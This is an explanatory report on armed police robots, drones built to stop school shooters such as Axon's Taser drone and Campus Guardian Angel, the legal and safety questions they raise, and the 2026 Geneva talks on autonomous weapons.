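The amendments would have improved the rule, but requiring a senior officer's approval would not have prevented the Dallas bombing, which the chief himself approved. The state law did more for public control because it forced the department to propose the rule in public, months or years before an emergency, when opponents still had time to object.

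### Would armed robots save lives?

Supporters of armed robots usually have a rare emergency in mind, such as a gunman who is still killing people and whom officers can't reach. According to the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, they often add that they don't currently plan to use such a machine. Others would rule out lethal weapons but equip robots with pepper spray or similar devices, hoping that officers who can keep their distance will shoot fewer people.

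Opponents expect that police who can use force without risk to themselves will use it more often. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called San Francisco's proposal "spectacularly dangerous" because equipment that police obtain for extreme cases ends up in everyday use. It cited military-grade Predator drones over protests and a police drone outside an activist's window. Weapons on robots could also misfire.

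Both predictions about force could come true at once. Suppose a police department deals with 100 standoffs a year. Officers shoot someone in 10 of them, and the other 90 end without force. After the department buys robots with pepper spray, officers shoot someone in only 4, but they use the spray in 40 others because it seems safe and quick.

| | Without robots | With robots |
|---|---|---|
| People shot | 10 | 4 |
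| People sprayed | 0 | 40 |
| People who experience any force | 10 | 44 |

Police shoot six fewer people but use force on more than four times as many, and most of the people they spray would have come out peacefully. Someone who cares mainly about deaths would probably accept this trade, at least if the spray rarely killed anyone. But this assumes the robots replace guns. If police still shot 10 people, the robots would add 40 injuries without preventing any shootings. Nobody has published figures that would show which is more likely.

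The record since Dallas partly supports each side. The Policing Project notes that American police have not killed anyone with a robot since, which counts against the fear that one lethal use would quickly lead to others. But police use of robots for less-lethal force has become familiar enough that California's governor defends it as something police sometimes do. San Francisco's drones suggest that use can expand without anyone being hurt. Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, write that the department began flying them regularly two years ago and has expanded their use faster than its written policy.

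### The drone that took a knife

An unarmed robot may provide much of the safety that supporters want. On 18 June 2026, sheriff's deputies in Sacramento County, California, surrounded a house while looking for a man wanted on parole. CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff* reports that someone had seen him with a firearm earlier and that he wasn't responding to negotiators. A drone found him in a corner of the garage, holding a knife. Deputies thought he was either playing dead or lying in wait.

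The deputies taped a strong magnet, of a kind used to recover vehicles, to the bottom of a drone. The pilot flew it to within inches of the man, and the magnet pulled the knife out of his hand. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026), the deputies then realised that he had an "altered level of consciousness" and was not setting an ambush. They sent in a robot dog to clear debris and a live police dog to seize him, and he needed treatment for a minor bite.

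Video of this kind is also publicity. The sheriff's office posted the video with the theme from *Mission: Impossible* and called it a nationwide first. It may have been the first for a drone, but Isaacs and colleagues mention that sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County disarmed a man with a robot in 2016. The account also leaves unclear why the deputies used the dog. They might have feared that the man had another weapon, but by then they believed he was barely conscious.

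Still, the drone ended the most dangerous part of the standoff without hurting him. His silence and the knife in his hand both looked like threats on camera, so deputies with a drone that carried pepper spray or an explosive might have used it on a man who was too ill to answer them.

### What the proposed rules would cover

The Policing Project proposes a moratorium on robotic force in its model rules for police robots. The rules would bar police from arming a robot for use against a person, using a robot in a way reasonably likely to kill or injure someone, or using one to physically threaten someone. The second prohibition matters because a heavy robot can injure people even when unarmed. A separate rule would bar robots from deliberately touching people without consent or blocking their way, except to protect someone during a rescue or to keep people away from a hazard.

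The Policing Project argues for a moratorium instead of a permanent ban because American police lack effective oversight and have too much protection from lawsuits, and because researchers know too little about how armed robots affect people. A task force could study the machines, consult the communities most likely to encounter them, and propose changes to the law, including an end to immunity for reckless or negligent injuries. This is a reasonable compromise, although a moratorium with no end date might differ little from a ban.

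The New York City Police Department keeps its ground robots unarmed. Under the NYPD policy of February 2026, supervisors in specialist units decide whether a robot is appropriate, and misuse can lead to disciplinary or criminal penalties. The department wrote that policy and could change it. Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) had recommended an early city bill against armed police robots as a model for other places. In April 2026 another council member, Jennifer Gutiérrez, proposed a law with a similar ban. Her bill doesn't apply to drones, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*.

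State legislators have tried broader bans, with little success. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S3049* (2025) would prohibit police from using armed robots, unarmed robots that might injure someone, and robots for surveillance. Legislators have introduced versions of it since the 2021–2022 session, and LegiList's *S 3049* shows that it was in committee in January 2026. Another New York bill would ban civilians, but not police, from arming robots. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* quotes a campaigner who called it an "important step" but wanted more done about police robots.

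California came closest to a statewide ban on armed robots that would have applied to the police. In 2024 the legislature passed a bill by Akilah Weber with no exception for law enforcement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because police sometimes use remote-controlled robots to deliver less-lethal force, such as to drive an armed suspect out of a building. Even Police Magazine, a trade publication for officers, noted that he repeated the police lobby's argument almost word for word. That doesn't necessarily make the argument wrong, but Newsom could have asked for an exception limited to barricaded suspects.

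The most detailed proposal is the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026). It would imprison anyone who made, sold, owned or operated an armed robot for at least 18 months. Nobody, including police, could use a robot to physically restrain a person. Police could use armed robots only to deal with explosives, to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and for related testing and training. They would need a warrant to use a robot wherever an officer would need one, and they would have to report all uses quarterly. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue and, if they won, recover their legal fees from the defendant.

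The exception for destroying property could become a loophole, because police who placed a charge against a wall with a gunman behind it might claim that they were only destroying the wall. The bill also has a small drafting mistake in its training exception, which refers to "clauses (ii) and (iii)" and so includes itself but leaves out clause (i), on bomb disposal. Read literally, the bill would let police use an armed robot to destroy a bomb but not to practise doing so. A judge would probably follow the legislators' intent, but a program might apply the literal wording.

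The House passed the bill almost unanimously, the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported. Supporters mainly cited crimes by civilians, including a plot to attack a Phoenix pride parade with an explosive drone. Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics* noted that the formal session would end on 31 July 2026. An earlier version of the bill failed in the 2023–2024 session, according to Governing. The ACLU of Massachusetts supports the ban and also emphasises warrants and public access to police records on robots.

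The table applies five of these rules to an explosive like the one in Dallas, a drone with pepper spray, and the Sacramento magnet.

| Rule | Explosive on a ground robot | Pepper spray on a drone | Magnet on a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's 2022 ban | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered |
| NYPD robot policy | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York City bill of 2026 | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered |
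| Policing Project's moratorium | Forbidden | Forbidden | Depends on the risk of injury |
| Massachusetts bill | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

All five would forbid what police did in Dallas, which has happened once. They differ on pepper spray and drones, which police are much more likely to want. EFF therefore argued in June 2026 that a ban has to cover both drones and ground robots and include less-lethal weapons and deliberate collisions. It also wants cities to stop buying armed machines, because a department that owns one will be tempted to use it.

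In 2026, the Office of Senator Jim Justice announced a federal bill for a pilot programme on police drones with "non-lethal devices", for emergencies such as a hostage-taking. The Federal Aviation Administration would run it. In Atlanta, council member Liliana Bakhtiari introduced the H.A.L.T. Act, short for Human Authority over Lethal Technology. WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026) attributes the measure to her concern about AI in policing and the military.

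Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, an EFF post of 30 November, wrote that many Americans were realising that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. This is true of most places but slightly too sweeping. Since 2018 federal law has forbidden anyone to fly a drone with a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration. However, pepper spray may not count as dangerous, and the law doesn't cover ground robots. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015. The original bill would also have banned less-lethal weapons, but legislators removed that ban after police lobbied against it.

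### What the manufacturers promise

Where no law applies, the manufacturer may be the only one setting limits. Boston Dynamics makes the robot dog that New York's police use. In October 2022, it and five other companies promised not to arm their general-purpose robots. Boston Dynamics also campaigned for the earlier Massachusetts bill, which would have bound its competitors. One competitor, Ghost Robotics, has built a robot dog with a rifle for the military, according to the ACLU.

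Skydio supplies many American police departments with drones, including entire fleets for answering emergency calls. In a podcast interview in June 2026, its chief executive, Adam Bry, discussed the belief that Skydio would stop the military from arming its drones. "This is an area where I've gotten some things wrong," he said. He now thinks it is misguided for people in a Silicon Valley office to decide which uses of the technology seem bad and ban customers from them.

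EFF concludes that Skydio won't restrict what any customer does with its drones. That goes further than what Bry said, because he was asked only about the military. He has a point, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and there is little reason to let a company decide what police may do. But his argument only works if elected officials have made the decision, and for police drones they mostly haven't. A company can also abandon a promise as easily as it made one, as Bry did in a podcast.

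Commercial incentives may also change. Axon, which makes the Taser, paused its own plans for stun-gun drones in 2022. In November, *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition* (Page, 2026) reported that it had invested $1.2 billion in Skydio. In the same interview, Bry described police drones as narrow tools for emergencies, with public oversight. *Skydio CEO's police-drone claims challenged by ACLU's Jay Stanley* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports Stanley's reply that police also use them for patrols and to monitor events.

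### May a person fight back?

The main academic study of the question is *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones* (2015), by the legal scholars Michael Froomkin and Zak Colangelo. They think it is obvious in most cases that people may use force to protect themselves against a robot's physical attack. Someone who breaks the robot damages property but injures nobody, so the usual limits on self-defence are easy to satisfy. They concentrate on harder cases, such as a drone that hovers over a garden and may be filming. A person can't easily tell what such a machine does or who controls it, so a mistaken belief that it is dangerous may still be reasonable.

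A police robot is different because the police may be entitled to use force. Nobody has a right to resist lawful force, and most states no longer let people resist even an unlawful arrest, though many let them resist excessive force. In Texas, for example, people may resist if the officer uses more force than necessary before they resist and they reasonably believe they must protect themselves immediately. That principle should apply when an officer acts through a robot, and arguably it should protect people more, since resisting a robot puts no officer at risk. But a jury decides afterwards whether the force was excessive, and a person who judges wrongly may go to prison.

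Damaging a police robot that only films or talks is much harder to justify. In its policy, the NYPD tells people not to interrupt its robots or try to take physical control of them. This is safety advice, not a criminal law, but obstructing police and destroying their property are crimes anyway. Shooting at a drone can also be a federal crime because the law treats drones as aircraft.

Fighting back against a police robot is also dangerous in practice. In March 2024 a man who had barricaded himself in a house in Barnstable, Massachusetts, shot a State Police robot dog three times. Officers then used tear gas and arrested him. Nobody had to shoot back to protect the robot, as supporters of these robots hope. But a bullet that misses a robot can hit a neighbour, and officers who hear a shot may not know what the target was.

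To reduce people's uncertainty about robots, Froomkin and Colangelo propose banning armed ones, requiring lights or markings that show what a robot can do, and giving each robot a number that identifies its owner. Their proposal also gives police a reason to support a ban. If everyone knows that police robots are unarmed, a frightened person has little reason to attack one that officers send in to talk with them. If a few carried explosives or pepper spray, someone in a barricaded room would have to wonder whether each robot that came through the door was armed.

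For most people facing a police robot, the safest course is to keep their hands visible, speak to the operator if the robot has a microphone, and complain or sue later. In New York they would have some evidence, though no video, because the NYPD logs where, when and why it used each robot, who operated it and who authorised it.

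## Drones kept in schools to stop a gunman

Two American companies have designed drones to stop a gunman in a school before the police arrive. The drones would wait inside the building, and an operator elsewhere would control them. Axon, which makes the Taser, announced its version in 2022 and paused it within days. Mithril Defense, based in Austin, Texas, makes a system named Campus Guardian Angel, which Deltona High School in Florida began using in autumn 2026.

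### Axon's three laws

On 24 May 2022 a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon announced that it was developing a small drone that could fire a Taser. Cameras in the school would stream to the police, a human operator would decide whether to fire, and software would help aim. Fortune (2022) reported that the drone could ram an attacker if the Taser failed. Axon wanted to incapacitate the attacker in less than 60 seconds and to finish the system in 2024.

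The announcement included "Three Laws" for such drones:

1. Humans make the decisions. An identified operator must accept legal and moral responsibility for any decision that affects a person.
2. Drones should save lives. An operator who isn't in immediate danger must calm the situation where possible, use the minimum force necessary and never use deadly force.
3. Agencies must publish their policies in advance. They must also record every use of force, and an oversight committee must review it.

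The name recalls Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, but Axon's laws restrain the people who own and operate the robot rather than the robot itself. The second law requires minimum force, which is stricter than the test American courts apply to police. However, the laws do not limit where the drones may be kept, and Axon could rewrite all three. The first law also makes the operator responsible but does not mention the company whose software helps to aim.

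Rick Smith, Axon's founder, compared the drones to fire hydrants and sprinklers. He noted that fires killed 3,500 Americans in 2020 and firearms killed 45,222. But more than half of those firearm deaths were suicides, and very few of the others happened in schools.

### Why the ethics board resigned

Axon had an ethics board of 12 academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. For over a year, the board had studied a narrower proposal, in which police would use a Taser drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school* reports that the board quickly ruled out crowd control and border patrols. All the members understood why police might want to use less-lethal force from a distance, but many doubted that 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality would use it well. Officers had already used ordinary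 Tasers on schoolchildren, elderly people and people in handcuffs. The board voted 8 to 4 against even a pilot study.

Axon's AI ethics board had never considered drones in schools. Members pleaded with Smith not to announce the plan without consulting them. He did so anyway, and nine of the 12 resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they objected to the constant live surveillance the plan required and said the plan had "no realistic chance" of solving the problem of mass shootings. One of the nine, the community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for the narrower pilot of Taser drones for the police, so opposition to the school plan was not limited to members who had rejected that pilot.

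The resigning members also accused Axon of exploiting the tragedy. PBS reported that Smith had rejected that charge in an interview because he thought the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. He then paused the programme, calling school drones "an idea, not a product" in a statement quoted by Police Magazine.

The board's chair, Barry Friedman, objected on more practical grounds that gunmen go into rooms and close the door. He recalled that the company replied it could cut holes in all the doors.

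Axon has since returned to the idea, but apparently has no product. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that by April 2023 the company was again describing less-lethal weapons on robots as a long-term opportunity. In an October 2025 interview, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Axon president Josh Isner on AI-powered policing, the $630M Prepared acquisition* (2025), Isner described school drones that would fly themselves to the gunman, while the police would still decide whether to use force. In June 2026, according to an automatically generated article on Barchart, he said Axon was still exploring Taser drones for tactical police teams and eventually for mass shootings, but that much work remained.

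An advisory council has replaced the ethics board. Axon (2026) says the council gives the company's directors "insight" into responsible development. When The Markup looked into the council in 2023, an Axon executive vice president led it and the council's website had no public reports.

### Campus Guardian Angel, from the alert to the collision

Justin Marston, who runs Campus Guardian Angel, got the idea from the small drones that Ukrainian soldiers use against Russian troops. Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* and Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describe how the system should respond.

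1. A member of staff sees someone with a gun and presses a panic button or uses an app.
2. The alert reaches an operations room in Austin. The team there includes pilots, a tactical commander, a person who tracks the gunman and another who selects views from the school's cameras. Others talk to the police and to whoever raised the alarm.
3. Pilots launch the nearest drones from boxes in the school. The target is five seconds after the alert.
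4. They look for the gunman using the school's cameras, the drones' own cameras and digital maps. The target for reaching him is 15 seconds.
5. The drones distract him with sirens and strobe lights.
6. They spray him with pepper gel.
7. If that fails, they ram him at up to 60 mph. The target for incapacitating him is 60 seconds.

People fly these drones and decide on each use of force, so the system is remote-controlled. It is less clear who makes that decision. Marston has said the company will ask local police for permission to use force but won't wait for approval in an emergency. A school shooting is always an emergency, so the exception covers nearly every case the drones are meant for.

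A company employee in Texas may therefore decide to use force on a teenager in Florida. A privately employed pilot presumably relies on the right anyone has to defend others from attack. Courts have not yet had reason to consider how that right applies to someone more than a thousand miles away.

The company calls the system non-lethal, but a drone that rams someone might kill them. If a drone weighed half a kilogram (an invented figure), it would carry about 180 joules at 60 mph, roughly one and a half times the energy of a baseball thrown at 90 mph. A baseball can kill someone it hits on the head. Blad (2026) reports in *Drones to Stop School Shootings* that the drones also have lances for breaking windows.

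### Schools, drones and money

Deltona has 39 drones in 13 boxes of three. The boxes are in places such as the auditorium, cafeteria, gym and several classrooms. A company employee told Tampa Bay 28 that the first installation was never meant to protect the whole school.

The other schools are behind schedule. In January 2026 Hartman's *Texas company pitches drone response to school shootings* reported that the drones would be operational at three Florida schools by the end of March. Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026) later gave August as the date for Deltona. In July ABC11's *Some schools installing pepper-spraying drones to help stop active school shooters* (2026) counted at least nine schools getting the drones. By October Deltona was using them, but officials in Florida and Georgia told USA Today that at least five participating schools did not yet have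 operational drones. The school district in Broward County, Florida, which has one high school in the pilot scheme, said it had not evaluated, endorsed or authorised any specific capability of the drones, including pepper spray.

Florida has provided $557,000 for schools in three districts, and Georgia has provided $550,000 for five schools. Schools that lease the equipment pay about 50 cents per square foot a year, including the pilots, and those that buy it pay about 25 cents per square foot a year for operations. Hartman gives the cost as about $8 per student a month, while Straight Arrow reports $8 per student without giving a period. The monthly figure must be right, because $96 a year at 50 cents per square foot implies 192 square feet per student, a normal size for a high school. An annual price of $8 would imply only 16 square feet per student.

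At that price, a school with Deltona's 1,700 students would pay about $163,000 a year. Education Week counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in 2026 by 21 May, or perhaps 30 a year at that pace. The United States has roughly 100,000 public schools, so an average school would have such a shooting about once in 3,000 years. High schools face a higher risk, but many of these shootings are disputes that end after a few shots, before any drone could arrive.

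Michael Dorn, a school-safety consultant, would first ask a school whether it had done everything else that is far more likely than drones to prevent deaths, such as practising lockdowns and training staff. Kenneth Trump, who runs a school-security firm, has been an expert witness in lawsuits after shootings. He says the complaints mostly allege failures of procedure, training and communication rather than equipment. Staff still prop doors open or let strangers follow them in.

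Marston agrees that schools need prevention and training. But he compares drones to sprinklers, and says he wouldn't send his children to a school that held fire drills but had no sprinklers. This is a fair answer to people who treat locked doors and drones as alternatives, though a school with a limited budget may have to choose. The comparison also has limits, because sprinklers have a long record of putting out real fires, and one that goes off by mistake only gets people wet.

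Deltona's staff see the drones as one more layer of protection. Trevor Autrey, the sheriff's deputy at the school, expects them to show him where a gunman is and to distract the gunman if the two have to face each other. Debbie Hixon, whose husband was one of the 17 people killed at a Parkland high school in 2018, told Tampa Bay 28 that the idea wasn't implausible but was hard to support before seeing it in action.

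### What the demonstrations leave out

Nobody has used the drones in a real school shooting, as Marston acknowledges. The public evidence comes mainly from demonstrations, about 25 of them by early 2026. At Deltona in May, three drones left their box and circled a plastic dummy with lights flashing until an officer tackled it. In January the company had run drills with police and actors at a school in Boerne, Texas, which was empty for the winter holiday. (The Texas Tribune noted that the district had no contract to install the system.)

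These events show that the drones can launch quickly and fly indoors. But a dummy can't run, hide among fleeing students or shoot back, and in an empty school nobody gets in the way. Marston admits that a gunman could shoot the drones down and that they can't get through doors or some types of windows. During a lockdown, teachers lock their doors to protect the students inside, but a gunman already in a classroom can shut the drones out as well.

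Finding the gunman is probably harder than reaching him. A drone that launches after five seconds could fly about 220 metres at 50 mph and still meet the 15-second target. But several teachers may press their buttons at once from different rooms, and Dorn warns that the gunman may have moved by the time anyone works out where he was.

The company also measures its targets from the alert, not from the first shot. Marston says most mass shootings are over in two minutes. Suppose that an attack would last exactly two minutes without the drones, that the gunman shoots at a steady rate, and that the company meets all its targets.

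| Time from first shot to alert | Share of the attack left when drones arrive | Share left when they incapacitate him |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 63% | 25% |
| 60 seconds | 38% | 0% |

If staff take a minute to press the button, incapacitating the gunman on schedule saves nobody. Any benefit then depends on sirens and lights distracting him enough that he stops shooting when the drones arrive.

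### A school shooting in virtual reality

One experiment has tested this kind of distraction, using ground robots instead of drones. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) analysed data from 150 male university participants in five groups of 30. Each participant played a gunman in a virtual copy of Columbine High School, the site of a 1999 massacre, and had five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as possible. In most conditions, an autonomous robot on each floor predicted where the participant was going. An "aggressive" robot raced to get in front of him, and a "passive" one followed five metres behind.

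| Robots | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| None | 35.2 |
| Aggressive, no other distraction | 32.1 |
| Aggressive, siren and lights | 29.2 |
| Aggressive, siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 |
| Passive, siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 |

The most effective robots reduced the number of victims by 46.6%, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. Across all robot groups combined, the reduction was 25.5%, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing many hypotheses.

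Smoke accounted for most of the reduction in victims. Adding it to an aggressive robot that already had a siren and lights cut the number of victims by 36%. Adding the siren and lights had cut it by only 9%, which may have been chance. Campus Guardian Angel's drones use sirens, lights and pepper gel. The group in the experiment whose robots were most like these drones had 17% fewer victims than the group without robots. A standard test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.11, meaning a difference at least this large would appear about 11% of the time if the robots had no effect. Pepper gel might work as well as smoke or better, since it causes pain as well as blinding people, but the experiment didn't test it.

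McClurg defends the use of role-players by citing earlier work in which such participants resembled real gunmen in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims. The role-players knew they were in no danger, though, and 20 others withdrew because they felt ill or upset. The robots were always given the gunman's identity and location, and their sensors and motors never made errors. Smoke that blinds the gunman may also slow people trying to escape, which McClurg proposes to study next. The result is a reason to test distraction further, but a school can't use it to estimate how many lives Campus Guardian Angel would save.

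Real shootings won't soon show whether the system works. At a rate of one shooting per 3,000 school-years, the expected wait for one across nine average schools is more than 300 years. Chris Curran, an education researcher at the University of Florida, has discussed an evaluation with the company and hopes to collect the views of teachers, students and others. Those views would help show whether the drones frighten children. Someone independent would still have to test whether the system works by measuring performance in drills, such as how often pilots pick the right person when they don't know the scenario in advance.

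### The wrong person

Trump and Curran worry that the drones could target the wrong person. Marston replies that people fly them under a commander who has at least ten years' experience of hostage rescue and can recognise a suspect preparing to shoot. Such a commander would probably do better than software, but would have only seconds to decide while watching moving video of a building he may never have visited.

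Some people carrying guns during an attack may be there to stop it. Deltona has a deputy and guardians, Florida's term for armed staff who protect schools. A drone pilot could mistake a guardian running down a corridor with a pistol for the gunman. Spraying or ramming the guardian would disable the person best placed to stop the attack. Uniforms or markings visible from above would help, as long as a gunman couldn't easily copy them.

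### The snack bag in Baltimore County

A false alarm at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, shows how a human check can fail. On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School after football practice with a bag of crisps. Software that looks for guns in the school's camera footage flagged the bag as a possible weapon. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it. But the principal didn't know this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for more police. They arrived with guns drawn, made the boy kneel and handcuffed him, but found no weapon.

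Omnilert, which makes the detector, said the process had worked as intended. This is true in the narrow sense that the software passed the image to people who recognised the mistake, but their decision didn't reach everyone who was acting on the alert. Guns are so rare in schools that even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms, as the earlier calculation for the weapon scanner showed. A cancellation therefore has to reach everyone who received the alarm, and as quickly as the alarm did.

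Campus Guardian Angel relies on staff to report a gun, which should produce fewer alerts of this kind. A drone with only a camera might even have helped the boy, since its pilot could have looked at the bag and told the police to stay away. But if the drone also carried pepper gel, a pilot who already believed there was a gun could have sprayed the boy before anyone cancelled the alert.

### Lost connections and intruders

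The pilots depend on a connection from Texas to each school. Tampa Bay 28 reports that the drones are encrypted and designed for low delay, but at 60 mph a drone travels 2.7 metres in a tenth of a second, and even a delay that short could be enough for a student to step into its path. If the connection fails, a drone could land, hover, or carry on and ram the last person the pilot selected, in which case nobody could call it off.

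Jay Stanley of the ACLU asks whether a student could hack into the system. Marston says the company uses many layers of security because an intruder taking control of the drones would be "catastrophic". A prankster might also be able to disrupt the system without hacking it. If hoax calls led staff at dozens of schools to press their buttons on the same morning, there might be no pilots left to respond to a real attack.

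### From gunmen to fights

A school that has paid for 39 drones will almost never face a gunman, but it will have fights, some of them in the cafeteria and gym, where Deltona keeps several of its drone boxes. The first extra use could be harmless, such as sending a drone to see whether anyone is hurt. Someone might then suggest using the siren to break up a fight, and later the pepper gel if a student had a knife.

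Tasers have a similar history. Stanley says police were supposed to use them instead of guns but often use them as an additional tool or a punishment. Former members of Axon's ethics board warned in a January 2023 report, described by The Markup, that more surveillance could lead schools to discipline students for minor offences. Black students would suffer most, because they are four times more likely to attend a high-surveillance school.

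No one has yet reported Campus Guardian Angel's drones being used on a student for any reason. The company is developing similar systems for workplaces and places of worship, but those would also be for responding to attacks. Schools would find it easier to resist using the drones for other purposes if the contract prohibited it and the pilots in Austin, who have to launch the drones, refused such requests.

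### Would a cheaper or faster system drop the pilot?

Cost gives the company less reason to cut pilots' jobs than it first seems, because real shootings are so rare that one team can serve many schools. At 25 cents per square foot, a school of Deltona's size pays about $82,000 a year for operations. If a team of ten cost $1 million a year, the company would need about 12 such schools to pay for it, so it probably loses money on the first few. But suppose it served 1,000 schools, each raised one alert a month, and a team spent ten minutes on each alert. The alerts would take 10,000 minutes a month, and one team on duty for 20 seven-hour school days is available for 8,400. Two teams could handle the average load, and the fees would pay for about 80, enough to cover most days when many alerts came at once.

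Speed is a stronger reason to automate. The need for speed has already weakened one human check, since the company won't wait for police approval in an emergency. In his 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, Smith imagines a drone that responds to the sound of gunfire and stops the gunman within two seconds, which would leave people almost no time to decide.

Some ways of saving time take less control away from people than others. As the two-minute example shows, waiting for someone to press the button could add 30 or 60 seconds, far more than a pilot needs to confirm a target. A system that launched drones at the sound of shots could save most of that time and still let a person decide whether to use force. But it would need microphones throughout the school, which the former board members opposed on grounds of privacy and accuracy. The pilot would also have to be free to take longer than 15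 seconds, because pilots have a reason to approve whatever the software suggests if the company judges them by how often they meet that goal.

### Rules for a pilot scheme

The former board members recommended accuracy and safety thresholds, approval by local lawmakers, written policies and a human decision on every use of force. Those are sound requirements for any armed drone. A school would also need rules about its particular weak points:

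- The school board votes in public on cameras, sirens, pepper gel and ramming separately. Broward's statement shows why a district shouldn't have to work out its position after joining.
- An alert permits the pilots to launch and look. They may use force only after the commander has seen a weapon and ruled out police and armed staff.
- A written agreement names who may authorise force, and who may do so if the police don't answer. The company accepts legal liability for its pilots' mistakes.
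- Anyone who cancels an alert cancels it for everyone at once, including the principal, the police and the pilots.
- A drone that loses its connection lands without using force.
- Nobody may use the drones for fights, searches, discipline or routine surveillance. The cameras stay off between alerts and authorised drills.
- Independent testers run drills without giving the pilots the scenario, using moving actors, closed doors and armed staff in plain clothes. They publish every wrong target and missed deadline.
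- The school tells parents about every launch and keeps the video for anyone who complains.
- The scheme ends on a fixed date unless the school board votes to renew it after reading the test results.

The rule on identifying armed staff could lead to deaths if a commander hesitated to stop a real gunman, so the drills should measure that delay too. Deltona could begin with cameras, sirens and lights, which would give its deputy the information he wants with much less risk of injuring a student. The school board could then decide whether to allow pepper gel and ramming after seeing how often the pilots found the right person.

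## Weapons that select people and the treaty talks of 2026

In Deltona, a human pilot would decide whether to spray or ram someone. Armies have stronger reasons than schools to leave that decision to the machine, because an enemy can jam the radio link to a drone, and an incoming missile may leave no time for a person to react. In November 2026 governments met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on weapons that choose their own targets. On 21 November they agreed to develop a text by 2028, but they have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

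### What makes a weapon autonomous

After a soldier switches on an autonomous weapon, its software compares what the sensors detect with a target profile, which describes the kind of object or person to attack. The Turkish broadcaster Anews explains that the soldier may not know which target the weapon will hit, or when or where. A landmine is a crude example whose target profile is enough pressure on a plate.

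Diplomats in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which prepared the Geneva conference, took years to agree on a definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Some delegations wanted the definition to depend on what a weapon was designed for. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a session on 4 September 2026 that it depends on what the system can do. Otherwise an army could describe a drone as operator-controlled and leave an autonomous mode in its menu.

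The chair also explained how much choice a weapon must have to meet the definition. If officers have identified a particular formation of tanks, a missile that picks one of them is attacking a group that people selected. If they send the missile to destroy any tank it finds in a valley, the missile selects the target, and the definition covers it.

### Why the Red Cross wants to protect people in particular

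The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, accepts that armies will use some autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles and radars, but it wants to ban those that target people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC says it is difficult to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not create a significant risk of breaking the laws of war.

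A person's legal status can change in seconds while their uniform and face stay the same. A soldier may attack an enemy soldier who is marching, eating or asleep, but not one who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Using a machine that couldn't recognise surrender would in effect be a refusal to take prisoners, which the laws of war forbid. A tank can also be out of action, but its crew's status doesn't depend on a gesture that a camera may miss.

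Armies might reply that they would use these weapons only where there are no civilians. The strip of land between North and South Korea is perhaps the best candidate, but some people who cross it are defectors, and a machine would have to tell them apart from attackers.

The ICRC also argues that anti-personnel weapons, once developed, could end up with police forces, criminals or armed groups. It thinks police use would probably violate human rights law, which allows force only as a last resort.

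The ICRC proposes banning any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning them. A weapon designed to target tanks would remain legal even though tanks have people in them. The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as warships. Its example is a civilian bus that briefly carried troops. The bus was a legitimate target while the troops were on board, but a weapon that attacked it an hour later might kill commuters.

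### Seven states propose a treaty

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. Separate protocols cover specific weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time.

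The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this one. Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, diplomats said in The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

Much of the final bargaining was over whether to "negotiate" or "develop" an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said that some delegations wouldn't accept "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the others settled for "develop". The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and in 2028 they will recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Agreeing to negotiate a protocol would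 have meant accepting that there should be one. Under the agreed wording, governments can finish the text and then decline to make it law.

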